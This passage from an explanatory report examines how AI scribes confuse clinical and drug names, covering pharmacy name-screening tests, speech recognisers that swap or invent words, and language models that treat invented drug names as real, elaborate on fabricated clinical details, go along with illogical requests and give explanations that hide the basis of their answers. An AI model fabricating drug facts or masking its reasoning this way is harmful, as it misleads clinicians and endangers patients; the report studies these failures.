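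Nineteen pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians took part. The researchers presented each name in conditions that made it hard to see, hear or remember. Participants typed the name they thought they had perceived and then chose it from a menu. The real-world error rates came from a patient safety organisation associated with a national American pharmacy chain.

Names with more laboratory errors also tended to have more errors in pharmacies. The average laboratory error rate had a correlation of 0.50 with the logarithm of the pharmacy rate, so the tests account for about 25% (0.50 squared) of the variation in that logarithm. That is less than in the study of pairs, as one might expect when a single number summarizes a name's confusion with every other drug.

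The 2017 programme report gave weaker interim results for the same 77 names, based on 36 participants. Correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.40, and the statistical models explained 12% and 18% of the variation. The later figure uses an average across the tests, which tends to cancel out random error and may account for some of the improvement.

Lambert and colleagues conclude that the two studies validate such tests for assessing proposed names. The evidence supports using them as one check among several, but about three quarters of the variation between names remains unexplained. Some of it is probably random measurement error, and some must come from conditions laboratory tests omit, such as where a pharmacy stores the drugs and which names appear together on its screens. The pharmacy figures also depend on staff noticing and reporting their mistakes.

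A regulator would still need to decide how many laboratory errors are too many. Lambert and colleagues propose testing the new name alongside a sample of names already on the market and rejecting it if its error rate is at the extreme high end of theirs. In four experiments, this method identified some of the names that had left the market because people confused them. It avoids an arbitrary limit like POCA's 70, though someone still has to decide where the extreme end begins.

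Even a perfect test for screening new names would leave thousands of old ones in use. Patient Safety Learning's *Addressing the risk of look-alike, sound-alike medication errors* (2025) summarises Denham Phipps's editorial on the study. The editorial considers how far to redesign the tools and surroundings people work with, and how far to make people adapt to them. Screening is a form of redesign.

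### Applying the scores to software

A developer could run POCA on every pair of drug names and test an AI scribe on the most similar pairs. That would be a reasonable start, but POCA might rank the pairs in the wrong order for a scribe. Its weights reflect human mistakes, and the FDA changed them when people moved from handwriting to menus. An AI scribe doesn't read handwriting or pick from an alphabetical menu.

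A speech recogniser works from sound, so the phonetic score is likely to predict its errors better than the combined score. A pair that scores 75 for sound and 30 for spelling averages 52.5, which is too low to appear in a standard POCA search. A language model works from text and context, and it may confuse drugs that doctors use for the same condition even when their names look little alike. Cetirizine and Cetraben, with a letter-pair similarity of 0.25, would rank low on any list ordered by spelling. People's tendency to mistake a drug name for a more common one might apply to language models better than spelling similarity does, because common drugs also appear more often in the text that models learn from, but this needs to be tested separately.

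Developers could copy the design of the pharmacy studies by recording how often a system confuses each pair of names and checking how well POCA, edit distance or human laboratory results predict those rates. A score that explains 37% of the variation in human errors might explain more of the variation in a speech recogniser's errors and almost none in a language model's.

Screening in advance also requires a list of names to compare. FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* lists four sources that the software searches, including RxNorm and the FDA's own database of approved drugs, with update schedules ranging from monthly to twice a year. Such a list misses even some real drugs because it centres on the American market. FDA cites a patient who took digoxin instead of diltiazem because companies sold both as Dilacor, in different countries. For each of 100 Iranian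 brand names, *Assessment of Orthographic Similarity of Drugs Names between Iran and Overseas* (Abolhassani, Akbari Sari and colleagues, 2017) found a similar-looking name, mostly from abroad, for a drug with a different use. Letrax, a brand of the cancer drug letrozole, resembles Letrox, a thyroid hormone.

A longer list would fix those gaps, but no list of real names contains "basilar ganglia" or "dimicillin" before a model writes them. Similarity scores can help only afterwards, by finding the nearest real term. This works well for "basilar ganglia", since "basal ganglia" scores 0.80 by edits and "basilar artery" only 0.60. But "dimicillin" is exactly three edits from both penicillin and temocillin, another antibiotic of the same class, so the score gives no reason to prefer either.

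## How speech recognition turns one clinical term into another

A speech recogniser weighs how well each candidate word matches the sound against how common that word is in similar sentences. When the sound is unclear, the recogniser can choose a more common word than the one the speaker said.

### Matching sounds to likely words

Traditional recognisers did this with two separate models, as *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) explains. An acoustic model estimated how probable the audio was if someone had said a given string of words. A language model estimated how probable that string was in the first place. The recogniser chose the words with the highest product:

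score = P(audio | words) × P(words)

Suppose a doctor says "mercaptamine" in a noisy room, and the audio fits mercaptamine five times as well as mercaptopurine. But mercaptopurine appears 50 times as often in the language model's training text, so it scores ten times as high and goes into the transcript. If the doctor had just mentioned cystinosis, mercaptamine would be more likely and might be transcribed correctly.

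These older systems could output only words in their vocabulary, so a drug name missing from it always came out as one or more other words, all correctly spelled.

Most current recognisers are single neural networks that learn about sounds and likely words together. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, describe how such a network builds a transcript from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of each token depends on the audio and on the tokens before it:

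P(transcript | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | token 1, audio) × …

Because the network in a current recogniser can join word pieces freely, it can spell a drug name that was absent from its training data, but it can also produce an invented name or a one-word blend. Substitutions of one real term for another remain likely, because real words make up nearly all the text the network learns from.

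In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a correctly transcribed word depends on its own stretch of audio. They replaced that stretch with silence and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell. In the six systems tested, 33% to 49% of correct single words kept at least half their probability. When the systems transcribed the edited recordings from scratch, they still wrote most of these words. Neighbouring sounds may have supplied some clues, and the recordings were lectures, meetings and audiobooks, not consultations. Even so, when a recogniser fills a gap in the audio, it can insert a plausible but wrong word.

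Speech recognisers make fewer errors on average when they consider which words are likely as well as the sound. In *MedASR* (2026), Wu, Variani and colleagues tested Google's small recogniser for medical dictation with and without a separate language model. Adding the language model cut errors by 12% to 15% on each of five test sets. Those figures cover all words, so they don't show whether recognition of the rarest drug names improved or worsened.

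### Why rare names suffer most

In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones on audiobook recordings. On a second set of recordings, it missed 3.2% and 66.7%, though that set had only 60 very rare words. Rare words are harder partly because recognisers have few examples to learn from. In *OWSM-Biasing* (2025), a standard recogniser performed worst on words that appeared fewer than 50 times in its training data, and 90% of the distinct words in that data appeared fewer than 100 times.

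The wrong words are often predictable. *Efficient Trie-based Biasing using K-step Prediction for Rare Word Recognition* (2025) describes a method that records which similar-sounding words a recogniser writes in place of rare ones, then reverses those swaps in later transcripts. A recogniser can also replace a medical term with an ordinary word. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, wrote "Annihilation" for "Inhalation" when transcribing a lecture on anthrax, according to *AI_LectureNote* (2026). A swapped drug name is harder to notice than this error because it can still seem plausible in context.

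Developers can reduce these errors by giving the recogniser a list of words to expect. Huber and Waibel tried this on speech from YouTube. Without a list, an older version of Whisper had an error rate of 48.1% on rare words and 5.0% on the rest. An add-on that accepts a list cut the rate on rare words to 5.7% when the list contained the right word. Adding 250 irrelevant words to the list raised the rate only to 6.7%. Long lists had a larger effect on VibeVoice-ASR, a general speech-and-language model, raising its rate from 4.2% to 27.9%.

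For a clinic, the obvious list is the patient's current medicines, which is short but omits any drug the doctor is about to start. A list of every drug the hospital stocks would include newly prescribed drugs, but also both drugs in many look-alike pairs. Huber and Waibel chose their irrelevant words at random, so their results do not show how well a list works when it contains both hydroxyzine and hydralazine.

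### Procarbazine for prochlorperazine

ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?*, a 2024 ISMP newsletter article, describes a pharmacist who received an order for procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, at 50 mg by mouth once a day. The patient's record showed no history of cancer or consultation with a cancer specialist, so the pharmacist called the prescriber, who had meant to order prochlorperazine, a drug used mostly for nausea. The prescriber cancelled the order and entered a new one for 5 mg of intravenous prochlorperazine as needed.

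The prescriber dictated the drug name into the hospital's ordering software, which showed him a list of drugs with ready-made doses and instructions. He selected the wrong one. ISMP says it is unknown which drug he dictated. He may have said the wrong name, the recogniser may have got the name wrong, or he may have picked the wrong line from a correct list.

The direction of the swap is a weak clue. Prochlorperazine is by far the more common of the two drugs, so a recogniser's bias towards common words should have favoured it. A slip in a menu can easily produce the rarer drug, as it did when doctors ordered cycloserine instead of cyclosporine. However, a recogniser designed for drug orders might treat every drug on its list as equally likely, and then the clue would be worth little.

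The hospital expected prescribers to review dictated orders before signing them, but this order went through with the error. Neither the pharmacist nor the hospital's medication safety pharmacist knew that prescribers could now dictate orders. The missing cancer diagnosis exposed the error anyway, and would have done so whichever step had gone wrong.

The article also repeats an example from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. A clinician dictated "sulfa [next]", and the software recorded an allergy to Xopenex, a brand of the asthma drug levalbuterol. "Next" was probably a command to move to the next field, and it sounds like the end of "Xopenex". A patient with this error in their record could receive a sulfa drug without any warning. The error is harder to spot than the procarbazine order because a patient can be allergic to almost any drug, so no diagnosis would contradict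 the entry.

Some hospitals add a disclaimer to dictated records, in one case telling readers to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred". This leaves the checking to people who did not hear the dictation, and the Xopenex entry contains no context to help them. More practically, ISMP recommends that hospitals test the software before using it, with sound-alike pairs such as clonazepam and clobazam and with realistic background noise. It also suggests that they consider prohibiting dictated orders for chemotherapy and other high-risk drugs.

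### What word error rate hides

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

A recogniser that makes one error in a 1,000-word consultation has a word error rate of 0.1%, whether it dropped an "um" or wrote hydralazine for hydroxyzine. Researchers still use general measures like this for medical speech. In *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext*, Schuster, Trögele and colleagues (2026) scored 29 recognisers on simulated German consultations by word error rate and two other measures of text similarity.

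*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes a separate error rate for medical terms. Its program keeps only the words in the correct transcript and the recogniser's output that match a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, then calculates the error rate on those. In PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock primary care consultations, medical terms make up 2.70% of the words, so a recogniser could get every one of them wrong and still have an overall error rate of about 2.7%.

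MedWER also treats a term of several words as one unit. Insulin glargine is long-acting and insulin lispro is fast-acting. If a recogniser writes "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine", ordinary scoring counts one word right and one wrong, but MedWER counts the whole term as wrong.

Behling tested small recognisers on the doctors' side of PriMock57 and on the Eka test set, 543 recordings of accented English with many drug names:

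| Recogniser | Eka: all words | Eka: medical terms | PriMock57: all words | PriMock57: medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

On the Eka recordings, the two general recognisers did about eight percentage points worse on medical terms than on all words, while MedASR did about equally well on both. On PriMock57, MedASR had by far the worst overall rate, probably because Google trained it mainly on doctors dictating alone, but its rate for medical terms was close to the others'. A good score on dictation is therefore weak evidence that a recogniser will work well in an AI scribe, which has to transcribe conversations.

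The medical-term rate does not count drugs missing from its list, which covered 78.6% of the ingredient names in a Canadian provincial drug file after Behling removed truncated and abbreviated entries. It counts "water" and "pain" as medical terms wherever they appear. The rate also combines omissions with substitutions, so it cannot show how often one drug replaced another. Behling's company sells dictation software and uses MedWER to evaluate it.

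### Results for stronger systems

Behling's figures come from small models using the simplest decoding method, which takes the most probable output at each step without comparing longer alternatives. We can infer little from them about the best systems of 2026. Wu and colleagues tested larger models on medical dictation. On a public set of radiology dictations, the overall error rate was 12.5% for the largest version of Whisper, 5.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for MedASR with its language model. On Google's own recordings from four specialties, Gemini's rate ranged from 10.0% to 21.3% and MedASR's from 4.6% to 8.7%, though MedASR had the advantage of training on recordings from the same collection.

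Wu and colleagues warn that writing "hypo-" for "hyper-" is a safety failure, but they report only overall error, so their results do not show how often this happened. *MedAstra* (2026) scores terms on a test built around medical words that are easy to confuse. Raw transcripts got 71.6% of the terms right and recovered 58.9% of the rare ones. Correction software then improved both figures.

Evidence on the newest commercial systems comes from everyday speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven live dictation systems on 106 English messages read by one speaker. Every system wrote the names of people and products correctly less often than other words. Deepgram had the widest gap, with 81.4% of names correct against 91.1% of other words, and only its gap was clearly larger than chance. Because there were so few names, even this gap added only 0.2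 percentage points to Deepgram's word error rate.

Mansoor and colleagues also count "near-misses", which they define as wrong words that differ from the correct word by one or two letters. By that definition, cycloserine for cyclosporine would count, but hydralazine for hydroxyzine would not, because they differ by three letters. A hospital using this category would need a looser definition for drug names.

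### Comparing the scores with clinicians' judgement

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether standard measures of transcription error reflect clinical harm. Two eye doctors compared 298 patient statements with a speech recogniser's transcripts of them. The recordings came from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and from mock primary care consultations. For each pair, the doctors judged whether the errors changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They agreed on 79% of the pairs and settled the rest by discussion.

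Word error rate was only weakly related to their ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.21 (0 means two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly). The best of the 28 measures, which uses a language model to check whether each sentence implies the other, had a correlation strength of 0.42.

A patient describing a possible allergic reaction was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat", then confirmed that the lips were affected. The recogniser transcribed the answer as "not so", which no longer rules out a life-threatening symptom. The word error rate was 11.8%, and the doctors rated the impact as significant. Another patient, asked about nausea, said they had "been feeling fine", which was transcribed as "it's sitting fine". This change was harmless despite a higher word error rate of 33.3%.

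Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately included many bad ones. Their result shows that word error rate is a poor guide to which errors matter, but a recogniser with a much lower rate may still make fewer harmful errors overall. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the errors, and its ratings matched the agreed ones in 90% of 50 test cases, compared with 94% and 80% for the two doctors' original ratings. Gemini needs the correct transcript to do this, so the method can help hospitals choose a recogniser but cannot catch errors during a consultation.

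### Whisper's invented phrases

A recogniser can also write words that resemble nothing in the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips through Whisper in spring 2023 and found invented text in about 1.4% of the transcripts. Of those, 38% included harmful content such as violence or made-up health conditions. Long pauses made inventions more likely. Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper had invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics" when transcribing another recording, and that hospitals were using the software despite OpenAI's warning against relying on it for important decisions.

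Those results come from old software. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips that had caused the software to invent text, and only 12 still did. They found no similar inventions in rival products from five companies and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

That conclusion no longer holds. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on recordings of company earnings calls, and all seven invented text. Between 21% and 44% of each system's transcripts contained invented text, but the researchers had picked clips on which the systems disagreed, so rates in ordinary use would be much lower. Most inventions were short, such as "thank you" or "okay". *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that newer recognisers such as Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for about a quarter of recordings that contained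 only noise.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that Whisper's large version wrote text for 87% of speech-free clips, and that adjusting its internal activity cut this to 27%. A simpler approach is to remove silent stretches before transcription, but this can also remove quiet speech. In one setup that Mansoor and colleagues tested, such a filter raised Whisper's error rate on whispered messages from 10.1% to 51.4%.

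None of these fixes addresses near-miss terms. Barański and colleagues counted text as invented only if it had no phonetic link to the audio, but "Xopenex" came from real speech that sounded similar. A filter for silence or noise would not have removed it.

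## How language models infer drugs from parts of their names

A language model can write the wrong drug even when the speech recogniser has transcribed every word correctly. One possible cause is the class affix, the part of a drug's name that shows its class. A model trained on many sentences about ampicillin and other penicillins learns that words ending in -cillin tend to appear near "antibiotic" and "infection". It can write a fluent and often correct sentence about a -cillin drug that hardly appeared in its training text. Pharmacists also infer a drug's class from its ending, but the ending gives only the class, and a model may fill in the rest with facts about a better-known drug.

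### Ampicillin, dimicillin and dimiglimto

Mo and colleagues measured how far models rely on the affix in a drug's name. For nearly all of the 655 affixes on the American Medical Association's list, they prepared three names. For -cillin, these were the real drug ampicillin, the invented name "dimicillin", which keeps the affix but has a meaningless opening, and the invented name "dimiglimto", which is meaningless throughout. They searched Google to check that no invented name belonged to a real medicine. A model will respond to dimicillin as it does to ampicillin if the affix alone is enough, and as it does to dimiglimto if the affix makes no difference.

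They tested ten models. The smallest was MedGemma, a medical model from Google with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most of the others had about 7 billion, but they also tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and three commercial models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash).

In a multiple-choice task, each model answered "What is dimicillin?" by choosing among the definition of the penicillin class, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In an open task, each model answered a question such as whether dimicillin is effective for a bacterial infection. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether the answer treated dimicillin as a real medicine. Its judgements matched those of human annotators in 92.3% of 300 test cases.

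In both tasks, models accepted invented names with a real affix more often than nonsense words. The larger models chose the class definition more often than the 7-billion-parameter ones, probably because they had learned more of the affixes. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1, did worst on the open questions and often treated even nonsense words as medicines.

The open questions help models somewhat by implying that the drug exists and mentioning a condition that suits its class. Mo and colleagues therefore also asked simply "What is dimicillin?", and the effect remained. It also appeared when they attached affixes to everyday words, as in "tablecillin".

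Asking the models to reason before they answered made them reject more of the invented names, but also slightly more of the real ones. The added false alarms could outweigh the benefit in clinical notes, where nearly all drug names are real. If one name in 1,000 were invented and reasoning made a model reject an extra 1% of real names, the model would raise about ten extra false alarms for every invented name in the notes.

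### The affix score

A correct answer about ampicillin could come from the ending or from what the model has learned about ampicillin itself. To separate the two, Mo and colleagues replaced each part of the name in turn:

| | Real class affix | Meaningless ending |
|---|---|---|
| Real unique part | ampicillin | ampiglimto |
| Meaningless opening | dimicillin | dimiglimto |

For each version they recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to the class definition, or to "yes" in the open task. The affix score is the share of the model's response that the affix produces by itself:

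affix score = (*p* with affix only − *p* with neither) ÷ (*p* of the real name − *p* with neither)

Suppose a model gives the penicillin definition a probability of 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.70 for dimicillin and 0.10 for dimiglimto. The affix score is (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.75. If the definition has a probability of 0.15 for ampiglimto, the same calculation gives the unique part a score of 0.06. The remaining 0.19 appears only when both parts are correct, which suggests that the model has learned something about the whole name "ampicillin".

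Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten meaningless replacements. They grouped 653 real drugs by which score was highest, provided it led the next by at least 0.1. They classed a drug as having no signal if a model's responses to its real name and to nonsense words did not reliably differ. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the non-profit institute Ai2, and Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

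| Main source of the response | OLMo, multiple choice | OLMo, open questions | Qwen, multiple choice | Qwen, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class affix | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 |
| Whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 |
| Unique part | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 |
| No clear leader | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 |
| No reliable signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes the 51–59% of drugs in OLMo's last row as ones the model showed no real sign of knowing. That description is fair for the multiple-choice task, where OLMo picked the right definition for only 21% of them, no better than guessing among four options. It is less clearly fair for the open questions, because a model that answers yes to every question also produces no signal. Meditron3 had 474 drugs in this group and still correctly treated 83% of them as real medicines.

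In multiple choice, OLMo did almost as well when it relied on the affix as when it used the whole name. It chose the right definition for 74% of the affix-driven drugs and 76% of the whole-name drugs. But the right answer in that task was the drug's class, which the affix indicates, while a clinical note must also name the right drug within that class.

OLMo's training text is public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each name appears in it. Of the 653 names, 37 never appear and 28 appear at least a million times. In multiple choice, rarer drugs had higher affix scores, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.21). In the open questions, the affix score had no clear link with frequency, and the model relied more on the unique part of the name for rarer drugs. Ai2's statement that OLMo relies more on the affix for rarer drugs therefore holds only in multiple choice, where the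 model chooses a class.

### Facts from the wrong drug

Antazoline is an antihistamine used in eye drops to treat allergic conjunctivitis. Naphazoline, which has the same ending, narrows blood vessels. When Mo and colleagues asked OLMo whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, its output described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels and does not treat the underlying allergy. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27. A score above 1 means the ending had more effect alone than in the real name, so OLMo was more likely to answer yes for made-up names ending in -azoline than for antazoline.

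This error may have another cause besides the shared ending. Manufacturers have sold antazoline and naphazoline in the same eye drops, so the two names appear side by side in text about eye allergies.

Seliciclib is an experimental cancer drug with an affix score of 1.43. When asked whether it works for lung cancer, OLMo described it mainly as a breast cancer treatment and credited it with results from "MONALISA", apparently a misspelling of MONALEESA, a series of trials of ribociclib. The shared affix can explain this confusion. OLMo also gave seliciclib the code name ABT-199, which belongs to the leukaemia drug venetoclax. The affix can't explain that error, because venetoclax has a different ending.

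Mo and colleagues contrast these answers with OLMo's answers about two drugs whose names it processed mainly as wholes, the antibiotic minocycline and the sleeping pill zolpidem. They rate both answers as correct, but the zolpidem answer mentions an extended-release version called "Zolpimistine", which seems to be a distortion of Zolpimist, a brand of zolpidem mouth spray. A model can evidently describe a drug correctly and still get a related name wrong.

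These are single cases, but the pattern also appeared among 70 answers, from several models, that treated an invented drug as real. Two annotators, one with a medical background, checked each claim against information on real drugs. They found facts traceable to real drugs in 78.56% of the answers. In 31.42% every claim matched a real drug, and the other 47.14% mixed such claims with made-up ones. The models often presented the invented name as another name for an existing medicine and then described that medicine.

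Models' explanations rarely reveal that an answer came from the spelling of a drug's name. Mo and colleagues asked OLMo, Qwen and Meditron3 to explain their multiple-choice answers for 70 affix-driven drugs each. The models chose the class definition 172 times and mentioned the affix in only 7 of those explanations. When the unique part of the name was meaningless and the affix was the only clue, they mentioned the affix in 22 of 109 explanations, and 12 of those 22 came from OLMo.

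Hedging is no better a guide to whether a drug is real. When Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invented name as a real drug, it expressed doubt in 1.8% of answers. OLMo did so in 27.1%, but it hedged slightly more often (28.3%) about real drugs.

### Where the inference happens inside a model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where the affix has its effect. They ran OLMo on a prompt containing a nonsense word such as dimiglimto. They then replaced the numbers for a single layer and token with those from a run with dimicillin, and measured how much more likely the penicillin definition became. A large rise means those numbers carried information from the affix.

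The effect was strong at the last token of the drug name, in roughly layers 2 to 10 of OLMo's 32, and at the last token of the whole prompt, in later layers. The model apparently infers the drug's class while processing the name and uses it later to choose an answer. Copying numbers from a run with only the unique part intact had much less effect. Qwen showed the same pattern.

Mo and colleagues also changed the behaviour directly by adjusting OLMo's eighth layer along a single learned direction. Adjusting it one way switched 84% of one group of answers from the class definition to "non-existent drug", and adjusting it the other way switched 76% of another group from "non-existent drug" to the class definition. A developer might use this to make a model more likely to reject unfamiliar names. However, the test covered only names with a meaningless unique part, so it does not show how many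 real drugs the adjusted model would reject.

The experiments on model internals used only 7-billion-parameter models, and they require access that companies rarely give to their strongest systems. The affix score is similarly limited because it needs the probability of each answer.

### Word pieces as a possible cause

The tokens, or word pieces, that a model reads do not always match the meaningful parts of a name. A model might split dimicillin into "dim", "ic" and "illin". If this mismatch caused the confusion, developers could fix it fairly easily by changing how the software splits words before training.

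Mo and colleagues found no significant link between a drug's affix score and how its name was split, measured either by how far the split was from the ideal one or by how many extra pieces it produced. This was true for both tasks in all three models they checked.

Older studies of biomedical models disagree about how much it matters where a model splits words. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) tested a model that splits terms into medically meaningful parts, such as "nephro" for kidney and "-ectomy" for surgical removal. It concluded that poor splits have little effect on training. *BioMegatron* (2020) reported that the set of word pieces mattered most for finding disease and chemical names in text, and that keeping a name whole worked better than breaking it up.

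All three studies concern how models process names they are given. How a name is split could matter more when a model writes it. If hydroxyzine and hydralazine both begin with the piece "hydr", the next piece determines which name the model writes, and a slightly higher probability for the wrong piece yields the wrong drug's name, correctly spelled. Researchers could test this directly by training two models on the same text with different splitting rules and counting the near-miss terms each writes.

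### Made-up terms in clinical questions

Models also accept invented terms that have no drug affix. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives examples such as "serum neurostatin", "cardiac spiral sign" and Helkand Disease, which one model described as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea. Each of the six models tested repeated or elaborated on the false detail in between 50% and 82% of its answers.

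The researchers then added a one-line warning to the prompt, reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for the best model, GPT-4o, fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference.

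A newer model, GPT-5, did worse without the warning and better with it. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that it adopted or elaborated on a fabricated detail in 65% of runs, and that a warning cut this to 7.67%. The warning helps and is easy to add, but every case in the original test contained a fabrication, so those results cannot show how often a warned model would question a genuine but rare term.

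The same group later tested 20 models on false medical claims, including wrong recommendations inserted into real discharge notes. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the claims, while most with over 30 billion accepted less than 25%. Larger models therefore seem better at rejecting false claims, even though they infer more from a drug's ending. According to a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, models with extra medical training consistently did worse than general ones. This fits Mo and colleagues' results for Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1.

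Names without a genuine drug affix can fool models too. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can recognise fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues report that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Nobody designed those names to signal a drug class, so their place in a list of medicines may have been enough to mislead the models.

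Some of this may be compliance. *When helpfulness backfires* found that models often go along with illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge to recognize the mistake. A model might likewise answer a question about dimicillin just because a user asked it. But compliance cannot explain all of Mo and colleagues' results, because their models accepted dimicillin more readily than dimiglimto when the questions were otherwise the same.

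These results matter for AI scribes because the language model often receives a wrong name from the speech recogniser. If the recogniser transcribes a patient's "hydroxyzine" as "hydralazine", the model might add "for blood pressure" to the draft. The invented reason would make the error look more plausible and remove a clue that could have exposed it.

### Wrong names that models write themselves

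Most of these experiments test how a model handles a false name in its prompt, not how often it writes one on its own, as Med-Gemini did with "basilar ganglia". *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used China's licensing exam for pharmacists, reports that several models made up drug names when answering obscure questions.

Exam scores suggest that the best models of 2026 have learned far more about drugs than the 7-billion-parameter ones. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on all 345 questions of a Japanese pharmacist exam for four leading models of mid-2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But an exam mostly covers drugs every pharmacist should know, and it spells their names correctly.

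A harder test comes from Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*. They gave four leading models photographs of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics and asked for a table of the medicines. Indian doctors usually write only the brand name, so the model had to supply the active ingredient itself. Each model processed every prescription three times, for a total of 600 runs:

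| Model | Fabricated medication entries | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 0.88 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 0.74 |

The count includes drugs that are not on the prescription, but wrong active ingredients for prescribed drugs were more common. The scoring accepted other names for the same substance but counted a different drug of the same class as an error.

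Somil and colleagues attribute most of these errors to gaps in the models' drug knowledge. Some could have come from the handwriting, if a model misread one brand name as another and then gave the correct ingredient for the wrong product. Giving the models typed versions of the same brand names would separate the two causes. The count also does not show how many of the wrong ingredients resembled the right ones, so it is not a rate of near-miss terms.

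Brand names rarely contain an official class affix, so a model must have learned which ingredient belongs to each brand. An AI scribe also depends on this knowledge if it converts the brand a patient mentions into a generic name for the note. Software could instead look up the ingredient in a drug database that covers the local market, which would prevent conversion errors whenever the scribe had the brand name right.

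## How often it happens: incident reports and audits of AI notes

Hospitals usually learn of a wrong-drug error only if someone reports it, and most errors go unreported. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*, Bryony Dean Franklin, professor of medication safety at University College London, estimates that staff report about 1 in 100 prescribing errors and 1 in 1,000 administration errors. To report an error, they have to notice it, be willing to report it, and find time and a free computer during a shift.

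### What incident reports leave out

Reporting rates differ between stages, so trends in the number of reports may not match trends in the number of errors. Franklin's estimates imply about ten reports per 1,000 prescribing errors and one per 1,000 administration errors. She also thinks electronic prescribing has moved name confusion from the later stages, where staff misread handwriting, to prescribing, where doctors pick the wrong line from a menu. That shift would increase reports even if the number of errors stayed the same.

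The Pharmaceutical Journal asked NHS England for LASA incidents from 2015 to 2025 and found that England's incident data also have no category for these errors. Staff can file a name mix-up under the categories for wrong or missing labels or for poor packaging, and often describe it only in free text. Two national reporting systems ran side by side for several years, so some incidents may appear twice. NHS England could list the drug pairs that staff reported most often, but it could not reliably tell from its data whether electronic prescribing had changed the number of errors.

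Staff are probably even less likely to report a wrong name in an AI-written note, because they must also realise that software wrote it. If the doctor corrects the draft before signing, there may seem to be nothing to report. Julia Scott, a pharmacist and informatics officer at an NHS trust, warns that AI scribes bring back the risks of spoken orders, such as when a scribe transcribes penicillin as penicillamine. The NHS had already issued a national alert in November 2025 about staff themselves recording penicillin allergies as penicillamine allergies. Someone who finds a penicillamine allergy in a patient's record may be unable to tell whether a scribe mistranscribed the name or a person chose it from a menu.

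### How harm reports code a confused name

Pharmacovigilance centres receive a different set of cases, because most of their reports begin with a patient's reaction to a drug. Regulators and drug companies code these reports with MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms that covers reactions such as low blood pressure, errors such as giving the wrong product, and confusion over a product's name. One report can be coded with all three kinds of term, but coders should not infer an error that the reporter did not describe.

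Suppose a patient faints after taking hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine. A search for name confusion can find the case if her doctor reports the mix-up. But if the doctor hasn't noticed it and reports only that she fainted on hydralazine, the case looks like an ordinary side effect. Even a correctly coded report may not show that the wrong name came from an AI-written note, unless the reporter says so in the free text.

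### Searching records for drugs that match no diagnosis

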